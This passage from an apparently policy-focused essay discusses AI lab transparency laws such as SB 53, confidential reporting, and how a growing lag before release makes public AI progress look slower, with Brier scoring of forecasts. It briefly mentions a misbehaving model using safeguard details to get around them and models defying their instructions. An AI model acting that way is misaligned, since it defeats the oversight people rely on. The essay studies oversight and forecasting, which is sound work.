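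*Trust but Verify*, from the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, describes SB 53 as an attempt to collect evidence before deciding on stricter rules. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue that California still needs better ways to test models and must make sure it hears about serious incidents. For now, indirect evidence can still help check what labs report. If a lab reports no progress in six months while its rivals advance and its own spending on experiments doubles, an official should ask why.

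### The case for secrecy

Labs have legitimate reasons to keep some of this information private. The share of computing power that a lab gives its internal models could reveal its research strategy, and news of a large training run could warn competitors months before a release. A detailed account of a lab's safeguards could help attackers, or a misbehaving model, get around them. Charnock and colleagues also cite a concern that labs may examine themselves less closely if they have to publish whatever they find.

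They reply that labs can publish a summary and give the sensitive details to regulators or evaluators in confidence, as companies do in financial audits. A lab could tell regulators immediately how a new model relates to its existing ones and tell the public after a short delay. These arrangements deal fairly well with the risk to trade secrets. Rivals can learn little from benchmark scores about how a lab trained its model, although a surprisingly high score could still show them that such performance is possible.

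Confidential reports help the regulator more than anyone else. If only the regulator sees B's scores, investors, forecasters and rival labs will go on guessing, and the rivals may race to close a lead that B doesn't have. States may not share the reports with one another either. Narayan (2026) suggests in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that they do so through a secure system that financial regulators already have.

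Another objection is the cost of compliance. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that stricter rules could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors that can't afford the staff to comply. OpenAI made a similar argument in 2025, when it lobbied against SB 53. One answer is to exempt small companies, as SB 53's revenue threshold does for its main duties. But exempt firms may volunteer less once their peers have to publish, which could make smaller labs harder to judge.

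OpenAI has since changed its position. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), its head of global affairs endorses the California, New York and Illinois laws and calls for mandatory federal rules. He writes that OpenAI is developing a way to report serious cases of models defying their instructions, including during internal use. This would make accidents more visible, but it does not commit OpenAI to publishing the scores of unreleased models. Almost all of the 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed favored transparency-based measures, but the group was divided over firm limits on AI development.

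### Forecasting when the release lag changes

Forecasters usually work from public models because those are the ones they can test. This doesn't distort the speed of progress if labs always hold their models back for the same length of time. Let $K(t)$ be the capability of the best unreleased model at time $t$, and let $r$ be the release lag. The best public model's capability is then:

$$P(t) = K(t-r)$$

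If the lag $r$ is constant, the public trend is the internal trend moved $r$ months later, with the same slope. A forecaster who knows $r$ can subtract it from the predicted date.

A growing lag between labs' internal and public models makes progress look slower than it is. Suppose the lag rises steadily from two months in one January to five months by the next. The first January's public models match what labs had in November, and the next January's match what labs had in August. The public therefore sees nine months of progress in twelve months. In general, if the lag grows by $g$ months each month, the slope of the public trend is $1-g$ times the true slope. Here $g$ is 3/12, so the public slope is 75% of the true one. If the lag instead shrank from five months to two, the public would see fifteen months of progress in twelve.

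Extrapolating the trend can make the error large. Suppose that, at the end of the year in which the lag grew, some ability is 12 months of true progress beyond the best public model. The labs are five months beyond that model, so they will have the ability in seven months. A forecaster who sees public models improving at three-quarters of the true speed will expect a public model with the ability in 16 months. If she still thinks the lag is two months, she will expect the labs to have it in 14 months, twice the actual time.

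Her prediction for the public model could still be right. If the lag keeps growing at the same rate, the public will get the ability in 16 months, as she forecast. She would see that forecast confirmed and never learn that her date for the labs was seven months too late.

The lag before release may already be growing, if employees of Anthropic and OpenAI are right that safety concerns were holding back their best models in late 2026. It would take a while to appear in the public trend. Epoch AI's index normally rises about two points a month, or 24 a year, and the growing lag would reduce that to 18. One model's score can be off by about three points, so the six-point shortfall after a year might be noticeable, but the 1.5-point shortfall after three months would not be.

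A slower public trend could mean that labs are holding back more, or that progress has slowed. Forecasters can distinguish the two by recording when each model entered internal use, as Anthropic did for Mythos Preview, and checking whether the delay before release is getting longer. They can also look for results from unreleased models. If a lab's public models have stalled while its internal ones keep solving famous problems, the lab is probably holding back more than before.

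### Keeping score

Outsiders can test their inferences by writing them down before the answer is known. A useful record includes the lab, the capability, the date and, where cost matters, a budget. "OpenAI is probably ahead" is too vague to check. A forecaster could instead write, "There is a 70% chance that on December 31, 2026, OpenAI had a model that could score 90% on this test for less than \$10,000," and check it if OpenAI later publishes the result.

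The usual way to score such predictions is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability recorded for prediction $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the lab had the capability and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Forecasters get the best score on average by recording the probability they believe.

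Many predictions about AI labs never resolve. Suppose an outsider makes ten predictions, each giving a 70% chance that a lab could match a rival's result. A year later, disclosures show that she was right five times and wrong once, but leave the other four unresolved. Her Brier score on the six resolved cases is 0.16, which looks good. But labs announce successes more readily than failures, so the unresolved cases may well be ones she got wrong.

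| How the four unresolved cases are treated | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Left out | 0.16 |
| All four labs had the capability | 0.13 |
| None of the four labs had it | 0.29 |

The true score lies between 0.13 and 0.29, so the forecaster can't yet claim to have beaten someone who always says 50%. Any forecaster should therefore publish the number of unresolved cases and this range along with the score. She can leave fewer cases unresolved by asking about things that labs regularly disclose, such as benchmark scores in the documents that accompany new models. An evaluator with access to the labs could also mark her predictions in confidence and publish only the total.

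To test whether rivals' news helps, the forecaster should record one probability before the news and another after it. Suppose lab A's announcement raises her estimate that lab B has a capability from 30% to 60%. If B turns out to have it, the squared error falls from 0.49 to 0.16. If it doesn't, the error rises from 0.09 to 0.36. Over many such cases, a revision this large improves her score only if B has the capability in more than 45% of them, which is halfway between her two estimates.
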